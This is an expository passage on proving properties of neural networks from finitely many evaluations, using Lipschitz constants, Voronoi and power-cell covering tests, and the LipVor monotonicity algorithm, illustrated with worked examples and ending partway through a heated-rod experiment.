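# Lipschitz constants and Voronoi-based bounds for verifying properties of learned functions

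## What finitely many evaluations can prove about a function

Lipschitz-based verification is a family of methods for proving that a function has some property at every point of a region by evaluating it at only finitely many of those points. The functions here are learned, meaning that their numerical parameters come from fitting data. The most common kind is the neural network, a chain of layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function (the activation). Computing a network's output at one input is usually quick, but even a small region contains infinitely many inputs, so it is impossible to test them all.

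A property such as "a better credit history never lowers an applicant's score" concerns every input in a region. A single input where the property fails, called a counterexample, refutes it, and anyone can check a counterexample by running the function on that input. Successful trials alone do not prove the property, however many there are. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on robust networks, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) likewise note that testing a classifier against a set of known disturbances gives no guarantee about disturbances outside that set.

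The annual competition for programs that verify neural networks awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation must supply an input, which the organisers run through the network. Rounding complicates this check, because an input very close to the boundary can violate the property on one machine and satisfy it on another. The organisers call neural network verification an open problem, despite years of effort.

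### Properties written as positivity

Most properties of practical interest reduce to a statement about the sign of one number. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) describes the problem as a network followed by a second function that turns the network's output into a single real value. If f is the combined function, the task is to prove that f(x) > 0 for every x in a domain. Under the stopping rule in *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019), the property is proved once a lower bound on f over the whole domain exceeds zero, and disproved once the search finds an input where f is negative.

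A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. It is robust at an input x₀, up to a distance ε, if it assigns every input within ε of x₀ the same class as x₀. If that class is y, let f(x) be the score of y at x minus the highest score among the other classes. The classifier is robust if f is positive on the ball of radius ε around x₀. This establishes that the prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. As Brau and colleagues note, a model that is confidently wrong at x₀ can have a valid certificate that it gives the same wrong answer nearby.

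To verify that a network g increases with its r-th input, Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2024), in *A Mathematical Certification for Positivity Conditions in Neural Networks*, take f to be the partial derivative of g with respect to that input and check whether f is positive throughout the domain. They treat a positive derivative as equivalent to g increasing, which is slightly too strong, because x³ increases everywhere although its slope at zero is zero. A certificate only needs a positive derivative everywhere to imply that g increases with that input, and this holds at least on a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points).

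Under its controller, a system in state x moves to a next state x⁺. To certify that such a system is safe, Mulagaleti and Del Prete (2025), in *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, look for a function h that is above zero on every unsafe state and at most zero on every state from which the system must remain safe. They also require h(x⁺) ≤ (1 − α)h(x) wherever h(x) ≤ 0, for some fixed α between 0 and 1. If h(x) is at most zero, then so is h(x⁺), so a system that starts where h is at most zero stays there and never reaches an unsafe state. The function to certify as positive is f(x) = (1 − α)h(x) − h(x⁺), on the set where h is at most zero. Strict positivity is slightly more than safety requires, since f could also be zero.

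### The Lipschitz constant

A list of positive values proves nothing about the points in between unless something limits how fast f can change. The usual limit takes its name from the German mathematician Rudolf Lipschitz, who first wrote down a condition of this type in 1864. A number L is a Lipschitz constant of f on a domain if, for every two points x and y of the domain,

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖,

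where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the points. If L satisfies this condition, so does every larger number. The smallest such number is the best Lipschitz constant. A proof can use any valid upper bound on it, at the price of proving less when the bound is loose.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the domain. A global constant holds for all inputs that the function accepts, while a local one holds only within a stated region. The function x² has no global constant on the real line, because it becomes steeper without limit, but on [0, 1] its smallest constant is 2. Self-attention, the central operation in large language models, lets each position in a text draw on the others. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) explain in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that self-attention similarly has a finite constant on any bounded region but in general none over all inputs. Most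 verification problems concern a bounded region, so a local constant is enough, and it is often much smaller than a global one.

The Lipschitz constant L also depends on how one measures distance. For example, take the function that sums the 784 pixel values of a 28-by-28 image. If the distance between two images is the sum of the absolute pixel differences, the best constant is 1. Under Euclidean distance, it is the square root of 784, which is 28. If the distance is the largest difference in any one pixel, the constant is 784, because every pixel can change by that amount at once. A value of L is therefore incomplete without its norm (the rule for measuring length). Distances below are Euclidean unless the text says otherwise.

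For a differentiable function on a convex domain, the smallest Lipschitz constant is the least upper bound of the norm of the gradient, the vector of partial derivatives. By the mean value theorem, f(x) − f(y) equals the dot product of x − y with the gradient at some point on the segment from y to x, so its size is at most this bound times the distance between x and y. No smaller constant works, because a short step along the gradient changes f at a rate close to the gradient's norm at that point. Convexity matters because it keeps the segment inside the domain. On a horseshoe-shaped domain, a function can rise gently from one tip to the other and take very different values at the two tips, even though they are close together.

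Finding the largest gradient of a network is itself a hard search over infinitely many points. A cruder bound comes straight from the weights. The spectral norm ‖W‖ of a matrix W is the largest factor by which W lengthens any vector, and it equals the largest singular value of W, a quantity that standard software computes. Let ρ be an activation whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For one layer, and then for a network g with weight matrices W₁ to Wₖ,

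‖ρ(Wx + b) − ρ(Wy + b)‖ ≤ ‖W(x − y)‖ ≤ ‖W‖ · ‖x − y‖,

‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ · … · ‖W₁‖ · ‖x − y‖.

The second line applies the first to each layer in turn. Some popular activations do not quite meet the condition. Luo and colleagues put the Lipschitz constant of GELU at about 1.13 and that of Swish at about 1.1. Each such layer multiplies the bound by its constant, so ten GELU layers multiply it by about 3.4.

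The product bound is always valid but usually far too large, because it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can. For example, one matrix might triple the first coordinate and halve the second, and the next might halve the first and triple the second. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product bound is 9, but together they multiply every vector by 1.5. Brau and colleagues describe the product bound as overly pessimistic for this reason. Much of the work on certified networks goes into either sharper bounds or networks whose layers have small norms by construction.

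### From one sample to its surroundings

With L in hand, one evaluation at a point p limits the values of f everywhere else. The Lipschitz condition allows f to fall by at most L times the distance travelled, so

f(x) ≥ f(p) − L · ‖x − p‖.

Every certificate in the following sections uses this inequality or a close variant. If f(p) is positive, the right-hand side is positive whenever x is closer to p than f(p)/L. The ball of that radius around p is called the certified ball of p.

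For a classifier, one evaluation can be enough to prove that the prediction stays the same throughout a ball around the input. If the vector of class scores has Lipschitz constant L, the difference between two scores has constant at most √2 · L. So if L = 1 and the top class leads by 0.5, the prediction stays the same within a distance of 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, of the input. With L = 100 and the same lead, the guaranteed radius is about 0.0035.

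Larger domains need many samples, and each point of the domain then does well to rely on a sample nearby. The Voronoi cell of a sample is the set of all points of the domain that are at least as close to that sample as to any other. In the plane, the cells of a few scattered samples are polygons that fit together without gaps, and each edge between two cells lies halfway between their samples. The covering radius r of the whole set is the greatest distance from any point of the domain to its nearest sample. A set of samples whose covering radius is at most ε is an ε-net, which is the sense in which Mulagaleti and Del Prete use the term. (Some geometers also require the points of a net to keep a minimum distance from one another. Nothing here depends on that.)

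A finite calculation finds the covering radius, even though it is a maximum over infinitely many points. Yang and Goda (2026), in *Exact construction of quasi-uniform designs over polytopal domains*, prove that if the domain is made of finitely many convex polytopes and the Voronoi cells are cut to those polytopes, the points farthest from the samples are always corners of the resulting pieces. This is because the squared distance to a cell's sample is strictly convex, and a strictly convex function reaches its maximum over a polytope only at corners. The covering radius is therefore the largest distance from a corner to its cell's sample.

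Let m be the smallest sampled value of f. Every point of the domain lies within r of some sample, so f(x) ≥ m − L · r everywhere, and f is positive throughout if m exceeds L · r. Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, uses this rule with the signs reversed to prove that nearby trajectories of a dynamical system converge. If every value on a grid is at most −L · r, the function is at most zero everywhere. The rule is sound but incomplete. Given a valid L, every function it accepts satisfies the condition, but it can reject a function that satisfies the condition too narrowly. It rejects some of these functions because it uses one radius and one worst value for the whole domain, whereas the exact covering criterion in the next section gives each sample a ball of its own size.

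### An example on the unit interval

Suppose f has Lipschitz constant L = 2 on the interval [0, 1] and is evaluated at 0.25 and 0.75. The Voronoi cells are [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1]. Their endpoints are each 0.25 from the nearest sample, so the covering radius is 0.25 and f can fall at most 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 below its value at the nearest sample.

Suppose both values are 0.6. Then f is at least 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 everywhere on the interval, so two evaluations are enough to prove that f is positive there.

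If both values are 0.4, the bound is −0.1 and the proof fails. No other argument from the same information can succeed, because a function with these values and this Lipschitz constant can go below zero. One such function has an M-shaped graph. It starts at −0.1 at the left end, rises with slope 2 to 0.4 at the first sample, falls with slope −2 to −0.1 in the middle, rises again to 0.4 at the second sample, and falls to −0.1 at the right end. It is negative between 0.45 and 0.55 and within 0.05 of either end. The constant function 0.4 passes through the same two points and is positive everywhere, so the two samples and the Lipschitz constant are not enough to determine whether a function has the property.

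Evaluating at three points, 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, reduces the covering radius to 1/6. If all three values are 0.4, the lower bound becomes 0.4 − 1/3, or about 0.07. For the zigzag, the evaluation at 1/2 would return −0.1, which would disprove the property.

A smaller L would also help, if it were correct. With L = 1, the two original values of 0.4 give a lower bound of 0.15, so anyone who assumed L = 1 for the zigzag would have an invalid proof that it is positive. The samples would not reveal the error, because two equal values are consistent with any Lipschitz constant. *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch* (2026) reports a similar failure in a method that certifies whether a planned motion avoids an obstacle. The experimenters deliberately supplied a Lipschitz bound that was too low. The largest slope they measured over the test region was about 32 times the stated bound, but the observed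 samples happened to be consistent with that bound, so the method's built-in consistency check passed. The method certified the plan as safe, and the true trajectory reached the obstacle.

Statistical methods do not need L, but their conclusions are weaker. From random samples alone, one can show with high confidence that a property fails on at most a small fraction of the region. The survey *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026) contrasts such results with those that assume Lipschitz continuity and can therefore rule out all violations from finitely many samples.

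A certificate that allows no exceptions thus needs a valid upper bound on L for the function f under test, over the domain in question. For monotonicity, this must be a Lipschitz bound for the derivative of the network, because a bound for the network itself limits only how large the derivative is, not how quickly it varies. The certificate also needs samples dense enough for the margin, which is the amount by which the measured values exceed the threshold of zero. If the smallest measured value is 0.1 and L = 2, the simple rule succeeds only if every point of the domain is less than 0.05 from its nearest sample. With L = 200, that distance must be less than 0.0005.

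## How balls and Voronoi cells cover the domain

Given a valid Lipschitz constant L, f is positive on the whole domain if the certified balls of the samples p₁, …, pₖ together cover it. Any point x then lies in the ball of some sample pᵢ, so ‖x − pᵢ‖ < f(pᵢ)/L and

f(x) ≥ f(pᵢ) − L · ‖x − pᵢ‖ > 0.

A certified ball excludes its surface because the lower bound is zero at a distance of exactly f(pᵢ)/L from pᵢ, and f may be zero there. In what follows, all sampled values are positive, because a value of zero or less would already refute the property.

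### The lower envelope

Suppose the balls miss a point. One might hope to combine several samples in some cleverer way and still show that f is positive there. Nobody who knows only the samples and L can do so, and the reason is a function called the lower envelope:

ℓ(x) = max over i of [f(pᵢ) − L · ‖x − pᵢ‖].

The graph of each term is a cone with its tip at height f(pᵢ) above the sample pᵢ and sides that fall with slope L. At each point, the envelope ℓ equals the height of the highest cone. A point x lies in some certified ball exactly when at least one term is positive at x, that is, when ℓ(x) > 0.

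The envelope has L as a Lipschitz constant, just as f does. To see this, let the cone of pᵢ be the highest one at x. By the triangle inequality, ‖y − pᵢ‖ ≤ ‖x − pᵢ‖ + ‖x − y‖, so

ℓ(y) ≥ f(pᵢ) − L · ‖y − pᵢ‖ ≥ ℓ(x) − L · ‖x − y‖,

and the same holds with x and y exchanged. The envelope also agrees with f at every sample. At pⱼ, the sample's own cone has height f(pⱼ), and no other cone is higher, because f(pᵢ) − L · ‖pⱼ − pᵢ‖ ≤ f(pⱼ) follows from the Lipschitz condition on f.

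f could therefore be ℓ itself, so if ℓ is zero or negative somewhere, the samples and L are not enough to prove that f is positive. An example is the M-shaped function on the unit interval in the previous section, which is the lower envelope of the two samples with value 0.4.

The formula comes from a theorem that Edward McShane and Hassler Whitney each published in 1934. The theorem states that a real-valued function with Lipschitz constant L on part of a metric space (any set with a notion of distance) extends to the whole space with the same constant. Gutev (2020), in *Lipschitz Extensions and Approximations*, notes that Felix Hausdorff had used virtually the same construction in 1919 and credited it to Moritz Pasch. Gutev also shows that ℓ is the smallest function that passes through the data and has Lipschitz constant L. The largest is the upper envelope, the minimum over i of f(pᵢ)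 + L · ‖x − pᵢ‖. If every sampled value is positive, the upper envelope is positive everywhere, so the data cannot disprove the property.

More samples bring the envelope closer to f. If two functions agree on the samples, their difference at x is at most the sum of their Lipschitz constants times the distance from x to the nearest sample (de Oliveira, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on Lipschitz-Minimal Interpolation*). The gap between f and ℓ is therefore at most 2L times that distance.

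A verifier who can read a network's weights has more information than the samples and L, and may succeed where the balls leave a gap. Knowing only that f is a neural network helps very little. De Oliveira and colleagues argue that networks with smooth activations can approximate any Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely, with an arbitrarily small increase in the Lipschitz constant. So if the envelope falls below zero, some network with nearly the same values at the samples does too.

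### The Voronoi test

It is hard to decide directly whether many balls of different sizes cover a region, especially in more than three dimensions. Polo-Molina and colleagues replace the question with one check per sample, and their LipVor algorithm, the subject of the next section, repeats this check as it adds samples. Let Rⱼ be the Voronoi cell of pⱼ, and let its reach be the greatest distance from pⱼ to any point of Rⱼ. If

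reach of Rⱼ < f(pⱼ)/L for every j,

then f is positive on the whole domain. The proof takes one step. Any point x has a nearest sample pⱼ, so it lies in Rⱼ, and its distance to pⱼ is at most the reach of Rⱼ. That is less than f(pⱼ)/L, so x lies in the certified ball of pⱼ.

The published version formally defines the cells over the whole space, where the outermost cells are unbounded and no ball can contain them, so one must first restrict every cell to the domain. The proof also assumes that a point outside the ball of pⱼ is farther than f(pⱼ)/L from pⱼ, when it could be at exactly that distance. This slip is harmless because the test uses a strict inequality.

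If the domain is a convex polytope, such as a box, the test only has to check the corners of each cell. The points closer to pⱼ than to one other sample form a half-space, so Rⱼ is the intersection of the domain with half-spaces, which is a convex polytope. As with the covering radius, the point of the cell farthest from the sample is always a corner. This can fail on a domain with a curved boundary. For example, if the only sample is at the centre of a disc, its cell is the whole disc, which has no corners.

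The Voronoi test accepts every function that the rule with one covering radius r accepts. That rule requires the smallest sampled value to exceed L · r, so every ball has a radius above r and covers its cell, which reaches no farther than r from the sample. The Voronoi test can also succeed where the single-radius rule fails, because the small ball around a sample with a low value can still cover its cell if the cell is small enough.

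### Two samples on an interval

The test can fail even though the balls cover the domain. Suppose the domain is [0, 10], with L = 1, f(2) = 7 and f(8) = 2.5. The certified ball around 2 runs from −5 to 9, and the one around 8 runs from 5.5 to 10.5. Together they cover the domain, so f is positive on all of it.

The Voronoi cells of the samples at 2 and 8 meet halfway, at 5. The cell [0, 5] extends at most 3 from the sample at 2, well within that sample's radius of 7. The cell [5, 10] also extends up to 3 from the sample at 8, but the radius there is only 2.5, so the test fails. The ball around 8 misses the stretch from 5 to 5.5, even though that stretch is well inside the ball around 2.

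One more evaluation, at 5, would remove the false failure in this example. The Lipschitz condition already guarantees that f(5) is at least 4. With samples at 2, 5 and 8, the cells are [0, 3.5], [3.5, 6.5] and [6.5, 10]. Their farthest points are 2, 1.5 and 2 from their samples, and the radii are 7, at least 4, and 2.5, so each ball covers its cell.

### Power cells

A different division of the domain removes false failures altogether. Write δᵢ for the radius f(pᵢ)/L. The power distance from x to pᵢ is

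‖x − pᵢ‖² − δᵢ²,

which is negative inside the ball, zero on its surface and positive outside. The power cell of pᵢ contains every point of the domain whose power distance to pᵢ is no greater than its power distance to any other sample. A large ball therefore claims more territory than a small one. If all radii are equal, the power cells are the Voronoi cells.

The balls cover the domain if and only if each ball contains its own power cell. Suppose first that they cover it, and let x be a point in the power cell of pᵢ. The ball of some sample pⱼ contains x, so the power distance from x to pⱼ is negative. The power distance from x to pᵢ is no greater, so x also lies in the ball of pᵢ. Conversely, suppose each ball contains its own power cell. Every point of the domain lies in the power cell of a sample to which its power distance is smallest, so it lies in that sample's ball.

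Bartolini, Calamoneri and colleagues (2010) used this fact in *Sensor Activation and Radius Adaptation (SARA) in Heterogeneous Sensor Networks* to save batteries by switching off sensors without leaving part of a field uncovered. Their sensors had different ranges, so ordinary Voronoi cells assigned some places to a sensor that could not cover them. They prove that if any sensor covers a point, then so does the sensor whose power cell contains it. *Sampling Conditions for Conforming Voronoi Meshing by the VoroCrust Algorithm* (2018) uses the same inclusion for balls in general.

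Power cells have flat sides, because the term ‖x‖² cancels when one subtracts one power distance from another. In a polytopal domain, the corners are again enough. On the interval [0, 10], the boundary lies where

(x − 2)² − 7² = (x − 8)² − 2.5²,

which gives 12x = 102.75, or x = 8.5625. The power cell of the sample at 2 is [0, 8.5625], and its reach of 6.5625 is below 7. The power cell of the sample at 8 is [8.5625, 10], with a reach of 2, which is below 2.5. Both cells pass.

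Some power cells are empty, and these pass automatically. For instance, let L = 1 and let f be 8, 3.5 and 8 at the points 0, 5 and 10. The middle sample's power cell contains no point of the interval. As Bartolini and colleagues show for sensors, the other balls cover the ball of any sample with an empty cell, so one can drop that sample without opening a gap.

### How far above zero the function must stay

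The power test shows whether f must be positive. The minimum of the lower envelope also gives the best lower bound on f from the data. In the example, the cone of the sample at 2 has height 5 at the left end of the interval and 1.75 at x = 7.25, where it meets the cone of the sample at 8. The envelope then rises to 2.5 at x = 8 and falls to 0.5 at x = 10. Its minimum is 0.5, so f is at least 0.5 everywhere on the interval.

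This number is how much error the proof can tolerate. If rounding or noise had made each measured value too high by up to 0.4, the envelope of the true values would still be at least 0.1. The power cells yield a slightly weaker bound. The power cell of the sample at 2 extends to 8.5625, where that sample guarantees only 7 − 6.5625 = 0.4375, while the sample at 8 guarantees 1.9375 there.

To find the minimum exactly, one divides the domain into regions according to which cone is highest. The cone of pᵢ is highest at x when ‖x − pᵢ‖ − δᵢ is no greater than the same quantity for any other sample. These regions form an additively weighted Voronoi diagram, which uses the distance minus the radius rather than the squared distance minus the squared radius. *PowerBin* (2025), a paper on sorting data points into bins, describes the boundaries of such a diagram as the intersections of cones with equal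 slopes and tips at different heights. *NSM Converges to a k-NN Regressor Under Loose Lipschitz Estimates* (2020) treats the lower envelope as a function made of one piece of a cone per cell.

Within a cell, the envelope is lowest at the point farthest from the sample. In the example, its lowest values are 1.75 on the cell [0, 7.25] and 0.5 on the cell [7.25, 10], so its minimum over the domain is 0.5.

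In two or more dimensions, these cells are harder to handle. According to *A Geometry-Based Approach for Solving the Transportation Problem with Euclidean Cost* (2017), the boundary between two cells in the plane is a straight line if the weights are equal and part of a hyperbola otherwise. A cell with curved sides need not be convex, and the argument about corners no longer applies. If only a yes-or-no answer is needed, power cells give the same answer and have flat sides.

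An empty cell in an additively weighted Voronoi diagram proves that the Lipschitz constant L is too low, but a diagram without empty cells does not prove that L is high enough. A cell is empty only if its sample's ball lies strictly inside another sample's ball. In that case, f changes between the two samples by more than L times their distance, which is impossible if L is valid.

The choice of diagram matters less when L is very loose. As L grows, the radii f(pᵢ)/L and the differences between them shrink, so both weighted diagrams approach the plain Voronoi diagram.

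### A separate constant for each cell

Plain Voronoi cells are still useful, even though the power test is exact and has flat cells, because they depend only on the positions of the samples. One can fix the cells first and then look for a Lipschitz constant on each cell separately, using methods that a later section describes. These local constants are often much smaller than a constant for the whole domain.

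Let Lⱼ be a constant that is valid only on the Voronoi cell Rⱼ. The cell contains its own sample, so the Lipschitz condition applies to pⱼ and any x in Rⱼ:

f(x) ≥ f(pⱼ) − Lⱼ · ‖x − pⱼ‖.

The cell passes if Lⱼ times its reach is less than f(pⱼ). In the example, suppose a local analysis shows that the slope of f between 5 and 10 is at most 0.8 in absolute value. Over the cell's reach of 3, f can then fall by at most 2.4 from its value of 2.5, so the cell [5, 10] passes without another evaluation. The larger radius, 2.5/0.8 = 3.125, is valid only inside that cell, so it cannot be used to cover part of a neighbouring cell.

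A bound on the gradient over the cell can serve as Lⱼ, because the Voronoi cells of a convex domain are themselves convex.

A power cell is convex too, but it may not contain its sample, as *The β-Delaunay tessellation I* (2020) notes. In the example, the sample at 8 lies outside its power cell [8.5625, 10]. A slope bound valid only on that cell does not limit how far f falls between 8 and 8.5625, so the bound would need to hold on [8, 10]. Computing the constants from the power cells would also be circular, because the cells' shapes depend on the radii, which depend on the constants.

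Gutev studies an intermediate case that avoids the circularity. Each sample pᵢ has its own number Kᵢ such that |f(x) − f(pᵢ)| ≤ Kᵢ · ‖x − pᵢ‖ for every x in the domain. The balls have radii f(pᵢ)/Kᵢ, and the power test remains exact because its proof works for balls of any size. The converse also holds. Replacing L with Kᵢ in each cone gives an envelope that still passes through the data and, by Gutev's inequalities, satisfies the condition at every sample. The Kᵢ are harder to obtain than cell constants because each bound must hold across the whole domain.

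### Domains that are not convex

If f changes by at most L times the straight-line distance between any two points of the domain, the covering criterion and its converse hold on a domain of any shape. When they fail, it is usually because L does not have this property. Suppose the horseshoe in the previous section is a corridor 10 units long with a gap of 1 unit between its tips, and the gradient of f has norm at most 1 inside it. If f is 2 at one tip, the ball of radius 2 around that tip includes the other tip, where f could be as low as −8 because it can fall by 10 along the corridor.

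If the domain is not convex, a safe way to get a Lipschitz constant is to bound the gradient on a convex region that contains the domain. This requires f to be defined on the whole region, which a neural network usually is. Another way is to measure distance along paths inside the domain. The extension theorem holds in any metric space, so the lower envelope keeps its properties under this distance, but the Voronoi cells no longer have flat sides.

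Lipschitz constants for single cells have the same problem. Restricting a Voronoi cell to a non-convex domain can split it into several pieces, only one of which contains the sample. A gradient bound on the other pieces does not limit how much f changes between the sample and those pieces. The corner check still works as long as the domain has flat sides, because each piece lies within the convex hull of its corners.

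### The cost of computing the cells

The size of a Voronoi diagram is its total number of corners, edges and faces. In the plane, it grows only in proportion to the number of samples n. In d dimensions, the largest possible size grows as n raised to the power d/2, rounded up, which is n⁵ in ten dimensions. Glisse (2021) recalls this known result in *Lower bound on the Voronoi diagram of lines in ℝᵈ*.

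Typical sets of samples behave better than the worst case. For points drawn uniformly at random from a cube, the expected size is proportional to n in any fixed dimension, according to *On the Complexity of Randomly Weighted Voronoi Diagrams* (2014). The factor in front of n grows exponentially with the dimension, however. Sikorski and Heida (2024), in *Voronoi Graph*, measured it on random points:

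| Dimension | Corners per cell | Neighbours per cell |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 29.2 | 16.6 |
| 4 | 191 | 43 |
| 5 | 1,250 | 95 |
| 6 | 9,720 | 210 |
| 7 | 91,900 | 480 |

In seven dimensions a corner normally belongs to eight cells, so at this rate a thousand cells have about 11 million distinct corners. Sikorski and Heida put the practical limit for exact diagrams at around ten dimensions. That is enough for a credit-scoring model with a handful of inputs but far too low for an image classifier with hundreds of pixels.

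Their program can also explore a diagram partially, by sending out random rays and recording the corners it finds. This is useful for estimating the volume of a cell but risky for a certificate, because the search may miss a corner that no ball covers. A safe approximation makes the cells too large. Leaving out some of the half-spaces that define a cell gives a polytope that contains the cell, so any ball that contains the polytope also contains the cell.

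The Voronoi test also works without a Voronoi diagram, because its proof requires only that the cells together cover the domain and that each cell lies in the ball of its own sample. Boxes on a regular grid, with a sample at the centre of each, also cover the domain. In d dimensions, the corners of a box with side s are its farthest points from the centre, at a distance of s√d/2, so the test only has to compare this distance with f(pⱼ)/L for each box.

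## Certifying that a neural network is monotone: the LipVor algorithm

When a bank scores loan applicants, a better credit history should never lower an applicant's score if nothing else about the applicant changes. A function with this property is partially monotone. A function g increases with its r-th input if, for any two points that differ only in that coordinate, the point with the larger coordinate has the larger output (or, in a weaker version, an output at least as large). "Partially" means that the condition applies to some inputs, such as credit history, while g may rise or fall with the others. An applicant with a better credit history but more debt can still score lower than another applicant, because the two differ in more than one input.

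Banks in the European Union can use their own statistical models to estimate credit risk, and the estimates affect how much capital they must hold. According to Polo-Molina and colleagues, Article 179(1)(a) of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation requires these estimates to be plausible and intuitive. They add that the European Banking Authority wants banks to examine the economic relationship between each risk driver and the model's output. A score that falls as credit history improves would be hard to defend on either ground. Plausibility is a looser standard than mathematical proof, but a proof of monotonicity would rule out such a score for every possible applicant, including those with combinations of inputs that never occurred in the bank's data.

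LipVor takes a trained network g and tries to prove that f = ∂g/∂xᵣ is positive on the whole domain. If g should decrease with the input xᵣ, f is −∂g/∂xᵣ instead.

### The steps of the algorithm

Besides f, LipVor needs an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of f, some starting samples, a small threshold ε > 0 and a limit on the number of rounds. Standard machine-learning software computes the derivative at a point almost as easily as the output. Each round has five steps:

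1. Evaluate f at every new sample. If a value is below ε, report that sample as a counterexample.
2. Build the Voronoi diagram of the samples, cut to the domain.
3. In each cell, find the corner farthest from the cell's sample p, and compare its distance with the radius f(p)/L of the certified ball.
4. If every ball reaches beyond its farthest corner, stop. The function f is positive on the whole domain.
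5. Otherwise, pick a cell that fails, add its farthest corner as a new sample, and start the next round.

Step 4 is the Voronoi test from the previous section, so its conclusion holds however the algorithm chose the samples. The choice in step 5 affects only the speed. Usually LipVor exploits its existing samples by choosing a corner that few other balls cover and whose own sample has a high value, because f is then probably high at the corner too, which would make the new ball large. With a fixed probability, it instead explores by choosing a corner whose sample has a low value. Such a corner is more likely to be a counterexample, and finding one early stops a search that cannot succeed.

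Success proves that f is positive, but a reported counterexample is only a point where f is below ε. If f is negative there, g decreases when xᵣ increases slightly. If f is 0.05 and ε is 0.1, g is increasing at that point, and the run does not establish whether g is monotone. One can then lower ε and continue, which takes more computation.

In practice, Polo-Molina and colleagues let the algorithm continue after the first counterexample. If f is negative at a sample p, it stays negative within a distance of |f(p)|/L, so the algorithm can also map where the property fails. If g should increase with several inputs, there is one derivative for each input, with its own Lipschitz bound. LipVor then gives each sample the smallest of the resulting radii, which is valid for all the derivatives.

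The published pseudocode sets its success flag and its count of covered cells only once, before the first round, so a run that fails the first test could never report success. An implementation should reset both at the start of every round.

### How fast the derivative can change

Because f is a derivative of g, L must bound the second derivatives of g. Polo-Molina and colleagues derive such a bound layer by layer from the weights and describe it as the first explicit one for the partial derivatives of a neural network.

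Layer l computes zₗ = Wₗoₗ₋₁ + bₗ and outputs oₗ = ρ(zₗ), starting from the input o₀ = x. Suppose that the slope of the activation ρ never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and that its second derivative never exceeds a. Let Jₗ be the matrix of derivatives of zₗ with respect to all the inputs, and let uₗ be its r-th column, which holds the derivatives with respect to xᵣ. By the chain rule,

‖Jₗ‖ ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₗ‖,

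‖uₗ‖ ≤ ‖wᵣ‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖Wₗ‖,

where wᵣ is the column of W₁ that holds the weights leaving input r.

When xᵣ changes, the output of each unit in layer l changes at a rate of ρ′(zₗ) times that unit's entry of uₗ. Differentiating this product again gives one term for the change in ρ′ and another for the change in uₗ. Let Dₗ be the matrix of second derivatives of oₗ, taken once with respect to xᵣ and once with respect to each input. Then

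Dₗ = diag(ρ″(zₗ)uₗ) · Jₗ + diag(ρ′(zₗ)) · Wₗ · Dₗ₋₁,

where diag(·) is a diagonal matrix with one entry per unit. The norm of the first term is at most a · ‖uₗ‖ · ‖Jₗ‖, and the norm of the second is at most ‖Wₗ‖ · ‖Dₗ₋₁‖. If Lₗ stands for the bound on ‖Dₗ‖, this gives

Lₗ = a · ‖wᵣ‖ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖² · … · ‖Wₗ‖² + ‖Wₗ‖ · Lₗ₋₁, with L₀ = 0.

For the last layer, Dₗ is the gradient of f, so the last value is a Lipschitz constant of f for all inputs, whatever the shape of the domain. A linear output layer has a = 0, so it only multiplies the previous bound by its norm. The published theorem, whose notation writes the matrices the other way round, refers to the first row of the first weight matrix, but this is correct only for the first input and should be row r for input r.

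The LipVor paper suggests a = 1, which is valid for most common activations but larger than necessary. The exact maximum is 4/(3√3), or about 0.77, for tanh and 1/(6√3), or about 0.096, for the sigmoid. In a sigmoid network with one hidden layer and a linear output, using the exact value makes L about ten times smaller and every certified ball about ten times wider, with no extra computation.

The squared norms make the bound grow quickly with depth. For example, if a network has three tanh layers whose matrices all have norm 2, with ‖wᵣ‖ = 2, and a linear output layer of norm 1, the product bound on the Lipschitz constant of g is 8, while the bound for its derivative is about 86.

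### An example with two hidden units

Consider the network

g(x₁, x₂) = 0.6 · tanh(x₁ + x₂) + 0.8 · tanh(x₁ − x₂)

on the unit square. To show that it increases with x₁, one needs four numbers. The first weight matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), and its spectral norm is √2. Its first column is (1, 1), which has length √2. The output weights 0.6 and 0.8 form a vector of length 1. With a = 0.77 for tanh,

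L = 0.77 · √2 · √2 · 1 ≈ 1.54.

At the centre of the square, f is about 1.05, so the certified ball has a radius of about 0.68. The corners are 0.71 away, so this ball just fails to cover the square. Without exploratory steps, LipVor then adds the four corners and the midpoints of the four sides, and stops with nine samples. The power test from the previous section would have stopped at five, because the ball at the centre covers all but the tips of the corners, and the ball around each corner covers its tip.

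A small change to the bound makes even the corners unnecessary. The norm of a diagonal matrix is its largest entry in absolute value, but the derivation replaced that entry with the length of the vector uₗ. In the first layer, the bound can use the largest entry of wᵣ, which is 1 here, instead of its length, √2. This gives L ≈ 1.09, the smallest valid constant, since the gradient of f reaches that norm near (0.66, 0). The ball at the centre then has a radius of about 0.97 and covers the whole square, so a single evaluation proves that the network increases with x₁.

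### A heated rod

The 2024 version of the paper reports two experiments. In the first, a network predicts the temperature of a thin rod of length 1 from the position x and the time t. The rod starts at temperature 0, and the temperature of both ends at time t equals t. Heat flows inwards, so every point warms up and the prediction should increase with t.

Polo-Molina and colleagues sampled 30 temperatures from the solution of the heat equation, added random noise, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 10 tanh units on part of the data. To push the network towards monotonicity, they added a penalty to the training objective:

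λ · Σ max(0, ε − ∂g/∂t), with λ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

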